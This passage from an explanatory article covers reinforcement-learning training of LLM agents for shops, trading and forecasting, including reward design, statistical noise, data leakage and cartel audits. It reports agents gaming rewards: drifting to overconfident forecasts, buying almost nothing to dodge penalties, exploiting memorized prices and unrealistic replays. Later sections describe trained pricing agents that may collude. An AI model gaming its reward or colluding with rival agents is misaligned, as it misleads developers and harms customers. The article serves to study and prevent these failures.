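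Judging each day's decisions by that day's takings can assign credit wrongly, because Wednesday's customers may have come for goods that the agent ordered on Monday. It is also noisier, because luck accounts for more of one day's takings than of a year's. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines credit from the whole run with credit from each decision's own step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on two benchmarks, one of them a simulated online shop.

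A graded score solves a different problem, which held back the StoreBench agent while every bad shop got the same score. *Towards Smarter Trading* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis on training a small model to trade shares, applies the same idea to penalties. The agent loses about half a point for an order slightly over the available cash and a full point for an order of twice the cash, both on top of a flat penalty. The update can therefore push the agent towards smaller orders even when every order in the group is too large.

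Neither sort of continuity removes luck, and cutting the same year into smaller pieces adds less information than it seems to.

### How long luck can hide skill

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A fund that beats the safe investment by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual ratio of 1. That would be a very good fund, but if its returns follow a normal distribution, it would still do worse than the safe investment about one year in six.

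To decide whether such a record could be luck, statisticians use the t-statistic, the number of standard errors between the measured average and zero. A value of 2 is the customary bar. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, give the link between the two for returns that are independent from one period to the next:

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of periods)

With an annual ratio of 1, reaching t = 2 takes four years. Using monthly figures doesn't shorten this, because the monthly ratio is only 1 ÷ √12, or about 0.29, so reaching t = 2 still takes 48 months (0.29 × √48 ≈ 2).

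Training has a harder job than this, because it has to tell a good policy from a slightly better one. Suppose one strategy has a ratio of 1.0 and the other 0.5, and both have the same known volatility. What matters now is the difference between their returns each year, whose variance depends on the correlation ρ between them:

years needed for t = 2: 4 × 2(1 − ρ) ÷ (difference in Sharpe ratios)²

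If the returns are independent, ρ is 0 and the answer is 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 years. If both strategies trade in the same market and share most of its luck, with ρ = 0.9, the answer is 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 years. It is smaller only because most of the luck cancels out, since a crash that hurts one strategy also hurts the other.

Real returns make these figures optimistic. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, point out that the usual test for comparing two ratios fails when extreme returns are common or when turbulent periods cluster together, and both are normal in finance. They recommend resampling the actual returns in blocks. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, also warns against converting a monthly ratio to an annual one by multiplying by √12. By the formula in Benhamou and colleagues, if each month's return has a correlation of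 0.2 with the last, an apparent annual ratio of 1 is really about 0.83, and the four years become nearly six. (The paper's verbal summary of this formula has the direction reversed.)

Trying more strategies also makes it more likely that a worthless one will look good by luck. According to an article in the *Notices of the AMS*, reproduced in a lecture by Donoho (2020), anyone who tries more than 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data is almost sure to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and no skill. Over five years, a worthless strategy's measured ratio has a standard error of 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45. The luckiest of 45 will typically be about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is a ratio of about 1. Reinforcement learning tries thousands of variations, though they are far from independent.

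An update can be useful without a t-statistic of 2, however, because many small updates add up if they point the right way more often than not. In the example above, the better strategy comes out ahead after one simulated year 64% of the time if the two have separate luck, and 87% of the time if they share it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same danger of updating in the wrong direction with noisy model graders, where an error as large as the real gap between a rollout and its group's average can turn a positive advantage negative.

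### Giving a whole group the same luck

In a simulator, unlike in a real shop, all the rollouts in a GRPO group can face the same customers, the same late deliveries and the same storm on day twelve, so they differ only in the agent's actions and their consequences. The conditions change from one group to the next.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calculates the gain from sharing the environment's draws between rollouts. If E is the variance in reward that comes from those draws and P is the remaining variance, the difference in reward between two rollouts has variance 2(E + P) with separate draws and 2P with shared draws. Sakib calls E ÷ (E + P) the *luck share*. It plays the same role as the correlation in the Sharpe calculation, so a luck share of 0.9 would again make a comparison ten times as efficient.

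Starting each rollout from the same random seed may not be enough. If the program takes random numbers from one long list, one extra call to a supplier uses up a number and changes every later customer. Sakib ties each draw to an event instead. In a shop, this would mean that the third attempt to contact a given supplier has the same outcome in every rollout, whatever else the agent has done.

Sakib tested the method by training a model with 2 billion weights to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with unreliable tools. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training. After 100 training steps with groups of eight, agents trained on shared draws completed 66.8% of the test tasks, and agents trained on separate draws completed 61.8%. Shared draws gave the higher completion rate in all three pairs of training runs. Sakib had registered a different measure in advance, which was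 success averaged over the course of training. On that measure, separate draws did very slightly better in one pair, and the result missed its target.

In a second experiment, the tools worked but the grader marked 10% of successes as failures. When the grader's errors were drawn separately for each rollout, 56% of the groups in which all eight rollouts had succeeded still showed a difference in reward, so the update penalized some correct rollouts. Sharing one draw across each group reduced this to zero, but the agents learned at almost the same rate.

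Sharing draws makes comparisons fairer but doesn't guarantee faster learning. Sakib constructs a case in which it reduces the noise in the reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the noise in the update. Under tool faults, over half of the groups with shared draws had identical rewards, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with about 13% of groups without shared draws. Ties should be rarer when the reward is a profit in dollars.

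The case for pairing runs by seed is stronger when testing finished policies. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared government policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Results from the same seed were highly correlated, mostly above 0.9. In one comparison of 44 runs, pairing by seed cut the uncertainty about the effect on output per head by a factor of ten. Sharma notes that pairing increases the uncertainty if the correlation is negative. This could happen in a market if one policy bets on rising prices and the other on falling ones.

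In a replayed market, every rollout from a given date sees the same prices, so the rollouts automatically share the same random draws. But this can't remove luck that depends on the agent's choices. If the recording contains a rally, the rollout that bought the most shares scores highest, and GRPO rewards it for buying.

### What each reward teaches

The developer first has to decide what counts as profit. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, uses net assets, meaning cash plus the cost of all unexpired stock. Rent, labour, a daily fee, fines and spoiled goods reduce this total, and only sales above cost increase it. Buying stock leaves it unchanged, but unpopular crisps still count at full cost until they expire. StoreBench's salvage prices give its agent more reason to avoid overbuying. If a trading simulator leaves out fees, an agent trained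 there has no reason to avoid pointless trades.

A reward can also encourage too much caution. Li added penalties for illegal or oddly sized orders, but in early runs a tiny purchase broke no rules and earned a small positive score, so the agent began to buy almost nothing. Li then gave negative scores to purchases below 2% of the account.

Raw profit has the opposite weakness. Say that a sound policy earns 5% a month on $100. A gamble depends on a coin toss each month, gaining 60% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The gamble's average profit in the first month is $10, twice that of the sound policy, and the gap in averages widens:

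| After 12 months | Sound policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance | $180 | $314 |
| Middle (median) balance | $180 | $78 |
| Chance of ending with a loss | 0% | 61% |

The gamble's average profit comes from a few enormous wins. An agent trained to maximize average profit should learn to gamble, even though the developer will probably end up with less money than they started with. Rewarding the logarithm of growth reverses the choice, because the sound policy then scores +0.049 a month and the gamble −0.020. Rewarding rank makes the problem worse, because a sound trader competing against five independent gamblers for first place wins about 9% of the time.

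Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Consider a second gamble that earns $10 nine times in ten and loses $100 the tenth time, against a sound policy that always earns $5. The gamble loses $1 on average, so raw profit gives the right answer in the long run. But GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the answer. In a group with two rollouts of each policy, the gamblers' combined advantage is as follows:

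| What happens to the two gamblers | Chance | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 81% | +5 | +2.00 |
| One loses $100 | 18% | −50 | −1.08 |
| Both lose $100 | 1% | −105 | −2.00 |
| Average | | −6.0 | +1.41 |

The division shrinks the disastrous loss to about the size of an ordinary win, so the agent learns to take the losing gamble. Turtel and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasting. Standard GRPO weakened the penalty for rare, confident mistakes, and 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, only 8% were, although the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence.

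Capping the reward can cause the same problem. Li compares each trade with doing nothing over the next five trading days and compresses the result into a range from −1 to +1. A gain of 2% of the account scores 0.76 and a gain of 5% scores 0.99. This keeps one very good or bad week from dominating the training, but it also means that losing 10% of the account scores almost the same as losing 50%. On a $1,000 account, this formula alone would give the second gamble a higher average score (0.32) than the sound policy (0.24). Li's agent must also set a stop-loss price with every purchase, at which it will sell if the share falls, and this should make large losses less common. Because the reward covers only five trading days, a purchase that takes a month to pay off earns nothing for that gain.

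The most direct protection against risk is to subtract a penalty for volatility or for the largest fall from a peak (the *drawdown*), or to limit the size of each position. Li limited position size by rewarding modest trades. Over 101 trading days, the resulting agent returned 1.96% with a drawdown of 9.2%. A version trained without the size rules put all its money into each purchase and returned 3.17% with a drawdown of 12.2%. The rules probably explain part of the difference, but the second agent also produced valid orders 73% of the time, against 31% for the first, so it could act on far more of its decisions.

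### Skill, luck and the tide

Li's agent did modestly better than the same model before training, which returned 1.22%, but buying the five shares and holding them returned 3.14%. The 101 trading days are also only 0.4 of a year, over which a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach a t-statistic of only 0.63. Li's training reward compares buying a share with leaving the money in cash, so it credits the agent for gains that come from a rising market. Suppose the market gains 20% and an agent makes 25% by borrowing enough to hold one and a half times its money in shares. The market alone accounts for 30% before interest, so the agent's choices lost money. A reward that subtracts the market's return, scaled to the agent's exposure, would show this loss.

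Even a long record of profit may reflect something other than judgement. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), a study of prediction markets, warns that large lucky payouts look like skill when traders are ranked by profit. It tests for skill by randomizing the direction of each trader's bets. Traders who pass may still have very different advantages. In basketball markets they may read injury news faster than others, and in geopolitical markets a few may have secret information.

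When an agent runs a shop, profit is more likely to reflect its skill, because a shop makes many small sales and neglected parcels lead to fines whatever the weather. The StoreBench agent had far more profitable runs after training, and luck is very unlikely to explain the increase. Small improvements are much harder to detect from profit. Over five runs of EcoGym's vending business, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $11,275 and a standard deviation of $4,141. With that much variation, confirming a 10% improvement would take about 108 independent runs of each version, or about 11 if both versions faced the same random draws and their results had a correlation of 0.9.

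The second premise therefore holds best where the agent's mistakes affect its results more than luck does, as in a badly run shop, and where the simulator can supply many fresh runs with shared random draws. It is weakest for trading, where the difference in returns between good and mediocre policies is smaller than the usual variation from luck in a single year. Telling two such policies apart takes 32 years of data, and a developer who trains on recorded prices has only the years on record. A simulator can generate that much data in an afternoon, but this helps only if its prices resemble real ones.

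## Training on past prices and on real events

Developers who don't trust simulated prices can train agents on past prices or real events. In a replayed market, the agent trades at recorded prices. In event forecasting, it estimates the probability of an event, such as a minister resigning by June, and is later scored against what happened. In both cases, the agent's actions don't affect the prices or events, and developers don't have to guess how customers or voters behave. But real events happen only once, many take months to resolve, and the outcomes of past events may already be in the language model's training data.

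### Scoring a probability

The usual penalty for a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the agent gives a probability of 0.7 and the event happens, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.7², or 0.49. The training reward is the negative of this penalty, or one minus the penalty.

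Say the evidence really does justify 70%. The agent could still report something else:

| Reported probability | Penalty if it happens (70%) | Penalty if it doesn't (30%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

For a true probability q and a report p, the average works out as

average penalty = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

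The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which the agent's report cannot reduce. The second is zero only when the agent reports what it believes. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives only 0.30, so training would teach the agent to claim certainty.

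Forecasters also want to be *calibrated*, which means that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. About 30% of such events should then fail to happen, so one failure reveals little, as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, measured over groups of similar forecasts. It can't be the only measure, because someone who answers 0.4 to everything is perfectly calibrated if 40% of the events happen. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25.

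GRPO can make a proper score reward overconfidence. Suppose one rollout forecasts 0.65 for the same 70% event and another forecasts 0.75. The penalty for the 0.75 forecast is smaller by 0.06 if the event happens and larger by 0.14 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.14 are both 0.042, the two effects cancel on average and the agent stays at 0.7. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes both gaps the same size. Because the event happens more often than not, the higher forecast is then favoured on average, and the agent drifts towards certainty, as it did for Turtel and colleagues.

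*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between answers. In the paper's experiments, the division steadily worsened the agent's probabilities but hardly changed how often the answer it rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

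A proper scoring rule can also give an agent too little reason to guess. If the agent must name next year's prize winner and gives its guess a 5% chance, being right barely changes its Brier reward, so it may as well answer "Unknown". *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions derived from news, with a bonus for correct answers added to the Brier reward. The model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. It was more accurate than when trained with the Brier reward alone, and its Brier score on the validation questions was no worse.

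### A first success with settled questions

In May 2025, Turtel and colleagues showed that a fairly small model could learn to forecast from real outcomes. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions, later adding 100,000 software-generated ones. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score, or −1 if it gave no readable number.

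On 1,265 later questions, the best trained version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190 (lower is better). The same model scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151, so the trained model was still well behind the people betting there.

The model saw each question only once, in date order. Turtel and colleagues warn that a second pass would lead to severe overfitting, because the model would already have learned how the questions turned out. Training repeatedly on the same recorded market prices carries the same risk.

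This agent also never learned to look anything up, since the headlines were already in front of it.

### FutureWorld and the wait for outcomes

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained agents on events that hadn't happened yet. Nobody can leak tomorrow's result, but the reward arrives a day late, so the training software has to store unfinished rollouts and come back to them. One cycle goes like this:

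1. Software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. One asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 would be between 84 and 85°F.
2. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and a sampling program picks 500 that cover a range of subjects.
3. At 20:00, the agent makes four attempts at each question. It has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The software saves each attempt with the reward left blank.
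4. At 20:30 the next day, other programs fetch the results from the original websites and fill in the rewards, which are again minus the Brier score.
5. GRPO compares the four attempts at each question and updates the weights. The update covers what the agent wrote, including its search queries, but not the text that the search engine returned.

The researchers did this for eight days with three models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They then gave the original models and all the daily versions the same 500 questions on a single day. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, and the Brier score and calibration error fell. The trained agents also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they hadn't practised. But the agents could visit prediction-market sites, so some of the improvement may come from copying the odds there.

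Waiting for real outcomes is slow and wastes many questions. On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer by the following evening, and the software discarded them. That leaves about 322 usable questions a day. At this rate, matching Turtel and colleagues' 10,000 questions would take a month, and matching their full 110,000 would take eleven months. Discarding questions also biases the sample, because some of them concern postponed or cancelled events. The agent therefore gets little practice at allowing for postponement.

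The design also restricts the agent to questions that should resolve by the next day. If it forecast an election a year away, the reward would arrive hundreds of updates later and would score choices made by an outdated version of the model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Forecasting* that large-scale training in live prediction markets isn't feasible because every exploratory bet uses real money. An untrained agent would have to pay for thousands of bad bets.

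### Learning what to look up

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, went back to settled questions, which removes the wait for outcomes, but let the agent search, open pages and pull financial data for up to ten turns. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if it never submitted a forecast. Training made a single pass through the questions, with eight attempts at each.

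Calibration error on 265 later questions fell 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. Two variants of the set-up reduced the error by 34% and 39%. The agent answered nearly 100% of the questions, up from 79%, and attempted 2.25 searches per rollout, down from 3.8.

The trained agent's Brier score was 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.25 a program would get by answering 0.5 every time. Afifi and colleagues present this result as beating the frontier models at about 5% of the cost. The questions were difficult by design, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the traders still scored 0.189. The agent learned to overstate its confidence less, which is useful, but it still couldn't find or use much of what the traders knew.

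Afifi and colleagues hid the market price because every model that saw it moved its forecast towards the crowd's. Without the price, their own model's Brier score was about 0.04 worse, a difference several times as large as any gain they measured from training. A comparison between two forecasting agents is therefore of little use unless both can see the price or neither can.

They interpret the fall in searches as discipline, because the agent stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing useful. The agent could also be searching less because a filter blocks pages that might reveal the outcome. In one of their published runs, the filter rejected the first two pages the agent tried to open. An agent trained with such a filter may search too little once it is removed.

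AlphaBet provides better evidence on searching. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 settled events and asked about most of them at several dates, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. The agent searched a fixed archive of dated news articles. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, because many questions had more than two. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. Training lowered the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626, and its top answer was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

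To find out where the gain came from, the researchers collected the articles that the agent had found before and after training and had several models forecast from each set. Every model did better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model did better than the original by about 0.06. So training improved the agent's search a little and its judgement of evidence much more.

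Outcomes are scarce, and an agent also learns more from each one when it forecasts the event at several dates. An agent trained on only one date per event did worse, scoring 0.668 against 0.626 for the full version, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The number of independent outcomes is still 1,028, however many times the agent forecasts each one. Even the best version was less accurate than the crowd.

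### Accurate predictions that lose money

A forecasting agent only has to be right, but a trader also has to decide which forecasts to act on and how much to stake. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as bullish, bearish or flat from daily prices, volume and technical indicators. After imitation training on labelled examples, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one, plus a check on the answer's format. Training made the model significantly more accurate, but when it traded on its predictions in a simulation, it earned less than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

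The reward counted correct classes and ignored the size of price movements, so it could score a losing trader above a profitable one. For example, seven of ten trading days might have a 1% move and three a 4% move. A trader who calls only the seven small moves correctly is 70% accurate but loses about 5% (7 − 12). One who calls only the three large moves and one small one correctly is 40% accurate but gains about 7% (13 − 6).

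A model can also be less accurate than the market and still profit by trading against it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the true chance is 65%, and the market price is 60 cents. A model that forecasts 90% is much less accurate than the market, but it pays 60 cents for a contract worth 65. This helps explain how Turtel and colleagues' model could be less accurate than the Polymarket price and still make $52 in a simulation of one-share bets against it, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation added a cent to each price for costs.

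One-share bets also leave out the choice of how much to stake, which can matter more than the forecast. Wang and colleagues applied five trading rules, without any training, to one archive of a model's probabilities for Polymarket contracts. Betting $10 whenever the model thought a contract was underpriced lost 10.7%. Betting in proportion to the model's disagreement with the market lost 55.5%, because the model disagreed most where it was confidently wrong. A rule that filtered out doubtful trades and limited the stakes gained 15.9%. With at most 58 trades per rule, that gain may well be luck, but the spread in returns shows that a reward based only on forecasts misses much of what determines profit.

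Rewarding profit directly, as Li did in the master's thesis on share trading, removes this mismatch but brings back all the noise in returns. The improvements in the thesis were small. For Qwen3-4B, its second model, training raised the average return from 0.52% to 0.90% and cut the largest peak-to-trough fall from 5.66% to 2.59%, but holding the shares would still have earned more.

### When the model already knows the past

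Replaying market prices from 2022 is good practice for an agent only if it doesn't already know how they moved. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day windows of that year, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, and its ranking of the movements had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

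Such memory can look like trading skill. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading systems, all using GPT-4o, in two half-year periods when the market rose by about the same amount. GPT-4o's training data covered the first period, in 2021, but not the second, in late 2024. Returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Two periods are weak evidence, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators shown to the agents, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

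*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for event trading. It tested an agent based on Gemini that traded just before companies announced their earnings. When the agent could see the company's name, it made 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

These tests used finished models, but memory could do more harm in training. If one rollout in a group buys a share because the model remembers that it rose, that rollout earns the most, and GRPO reinforces the reliance on memory. Li and colleagues produced a similar effect with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They trained two models on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on months within that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, but both became about a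 fifth less accurate on unseen data.

The simplest protection is to use only events that happened after the model's release, as Afifi and colleagues did. This leaves a developer with months of data instead of decades, and each new model leaves even less. An alternative is to disguise the historical data. Wang's benchmark can replace company names with codes, remove dates, mask the names of well-known executives and products, and rescale every price series to start at 100.

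An agent that knows nothing of the outcome can still look it up. Many developers rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. They found four causes:

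- Somebody had updated an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar showed current news. A 2016 article carried a link to a report of a December 2023 missile launch.
- The page's date was wrong. One page dated 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something was missing. A timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025 listed no war, which suggests that there wasn't one.

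On questions where a page revealed the answer, a model that read only clean pages scored 0.24, about the same as always answering 0.5. With the leaking pages, it scored about 0.11.

Afifi and colleagues put three filters between the web and their agent. A blocklist keeps out prediction-market sites and their copies. A date filter then removes pages from after the cutoff date and deletes lines that mention later facts. Claude Haiku then reads each remaining result with the question and the cutoff date and decides whether to keep it, which can catch undated pages and indirect hints. Ye and colleagues used their archive of dated articles instead of live search.

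*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that choosing questions with hindsight can give away the answers. Filtering search results can't fix this. Suppose a developer collects settled questions in June and includes "Will the minister resign by December?" That question can only have settled by June if the minister resigned, so an agent can learn that the answer to questions of this type is always yes. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their test set by including only questions whose original closing date had passed.

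Timing within a day matters too. Many recordings match news to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears beside the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells after bad. The rule made 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared only after its minute of publication and the trade took place at the next opening. An agent trained on the date-matched data would learn to trade on news that had not yet been published.

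Wang's software also checks for leaks by replacing everything after a cut-off day with random prices and headlines. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, future data has leaked. When the cut-offs were days on which the agent made a decision, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the cut-offs were fixed in advance.

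### Orders too large for the recorded price

Forecasting has one advantage over replayed trading, which is that the temperature in Dallas really doesn't depend on what the agent says about it. A share price does depend on who is buying. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give an example of an order book, the list of offers waiting at an exchange. The cheapest shares on sale are:

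| Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|
| $585.94 | 200 |
| $585.98 | 200 |
| $586.10 | 200 |
| $586.89 | 300 |

Suppose an agent wants to buy 900 shares and correctly predicts that it can soon sell them at $586.20. A simple replay fills the whole order at the best recorded price, $585.94, for a profit of $234. A real order that large would use up all four rows and pay $586.30 per share on average, so the agent would lose about $91. An agent trained in the simple replay would learn to make this trade, and to make it larger, because the replay's profit grows with every share.

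A developer can add a charge that grows with order size. Wang's benchmark multiplies a stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's size as a fraction of average daily volume. For a stock with 2% volatility, an order for 1% of average daily volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order a quarter of that size costs an extra 0.1%. The benchmark rejects any order above 1%. More detailed replays rebuild the whole order book, so a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers, as it would at an exchange.

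The other traders don't react to the agent in either method. In a detailed replay, the orders that follow the agent's are the ones people placed on the day, when its order wasn't there. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains that the replay becomes less realistic the more the agent trades, because the recorded orders enter an order book that looks less and less like the one traders saw when they placed them. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends replay on the grounds that the recording is exact if the agent does nothing and should be roughly right if its orders are small.

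The assumption that an agent's trades don't move prices is reasonable for an agent with a few thousand dollars in large US shares, but not for one that handles a pension fund's sales or bets on a Polymarket question that few people trade. Balch and colleagues warn that a learning agent may learn to exploit price patterns that would disappear if the market could respond. Sellers in a recording can't raise their prices when they notice a large buyer, so the agent can't learn to hide its intentions.

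## Training against simulated rivals and customers

In a responsive market, the other participants react to the agent, so it can practise things that a recording doesn't allow, such as spreading out a large order or avoiding provoking a competitor into a price war. But the developer has to supply those participants, and the agent adapts to the ones it trains with.

### Who else is in the market

Scripted participants take the least computing power to run. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives every simulated shopper a hidden personality, such as bargain hunter or ethical shopper. A formula compares each seller's slogan with that personality to decide which sellers the shopper notices, and the shopper buys from the one with the lowest price. Because scripts follow known rules, it is fairly easy to work out why an agent learned what it did. But the agent can only learn to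 handle reactions that the programmer wrote.

In self-play, the method used to train AlphaZero, the other participants are copies of the agent. They improve as it improves, but they also share its habits. If the agent never cuts its prices suddenly, its copies won't either, so it gets no practice at responding to sudden cuts.

A developer can also use other language models as rivals. The sellers in Market-Bench are twenty different models, which bid against each other for stock before they set prices and write slogans. Such rivals can respond to situations that no script covers, but they cost more to run and make mistakes that few real businesses would. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, while Qwen3-30B made nothing because it never placed a valid bid. Zheng and colleagues only tested these models and did not train them, but an agent trained in the same market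 would partly learn how to beat competitors that fail to place valid bids.

The last approach is to imitate the traders behind historical prices. In *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Yu took minute-by-minute prices from 2019 to 2024 for QQQ, a fund that follows the NASDAQ-100 share index, and divided them into stretches between market highs and lows. In each stretch, they labelled every minute "buy", "sell" or "hold" according to what the price did next, then trained a small network to reproduce the labels. This produced ten artificial traders, including one that traded constantly and one that never traded. Another network, trained to match real prices, converts the ten traders' orders into the next price change. The agent in training adds its own orders to theirs, so it can move the price.

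Recorded prices don't show who traded or why, so these networks imitate someone with perfect hindsight rather than real traders. The data also can't show how far the networks' orders would have moved the market, because the networks never traded in it.

The agent that Zhang and Yu trained in this market is a small trading network, not a language model. Over 12 unseen periods it returned 1.98% on average, compared with 0.96% for holding the fund, and its largest fall averaged 4.97%, compared with 9.11%. It lost 6.6% in falling markets, where holding lost 14.2%, and gained 12.2% in rising ones, where holding gained 18.6%. An investor who kept 40% of their money in cash would have lost about 8.5% and gained about 11.2%, so much of the reduction in losses probably comes from owning less of the fund. The test periods used recorded prices, which can't react to the agent's trades, so the results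 don't show whether it learned to manage its own effect on prices, which was the reason for building a responsive market.

### Two small markets with known answers

It is easier to see what an agent has learned in a market simple enough to solve on paper. Tran and Yu used two.

In the pricing game, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to supply. Both choose a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one firm or from neither. Their formula for demand gives these results for every 100 potential customers:

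| Both firms charge | Each sells to | Each earns |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | 47 customers | $22.30 |
| $1.93 | 36 customers | $33.75 |

The lower price, the benchmark for competition, is the *Nash equilibrium*, where neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. The higher price, the benchmark for a cartel, is what a single owner of both firms would charge. At the cartel price, each firm is tempted to cheat. A firm that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.93 earns about $41 in that period.

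In the trading market, two traders know what an asset is worth. Other people place random orders, and a dealer who sees only the total of all orders sets the price. The more the informed traders buy, the more the price rises against them. If a share is worth $1 more than usual, each informed trader buys about 707 shares at the Nash equilibrium, the price rises by 67 cents on average, and each earns $236. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy only 530 shares, the price would rise by 50 cents, and each would earn $265.

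Two firms that charge high prices may be running a cartel, or they may just be bad at pricing. In economics, a cartel holds together because each member expects the others to punish it for cheating, so the test is how one firm would respond if the other cheated. Past prices can't show this if neither firm has ever cheated.

### Forcing one firm to cheat

Tran and Yu answer it by making a firm cheat in a copy of the market. Suppose both firms are charging $1.81. The researchers clone the market, including the firms' histories and all future random draws. In the clone, they force one firm to charge $1.63 for a single period, then let both versions continue. If the other firm next charges $1.63 in the clone but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1. If it charges $1.81 in both, its response is 0.

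Even without a cartel, a firm that cares only about the current period would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 times as much. Tran and Yu therefore say that a pair of trained agents enforces a cartel only if it meets three conditions. Its prices must be at least halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, its response to a cut must be larger than this normal one, and the firm that made the cut must lose money by it over nine periods.

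One check applies the method to agents known to punish price cuts. Simple table-based learners, which had punished price cuts in earlier research, responded by 1.3, and a language model instructed to punish responded by 1.72. Another check multiplies every cost and price by ten. An agent that understands the market should then charge ten times as much, but one that has memorized a number won't.

The audit requires copying the market, which is easy in a simulator. For an agent already at work in a real market, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica or comparing similar markets, though the results are less certain.

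### What the agents learned from each rival

Most of the experiments used the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Before training, it charged nearly four times the monopoly price on average and made very little money.

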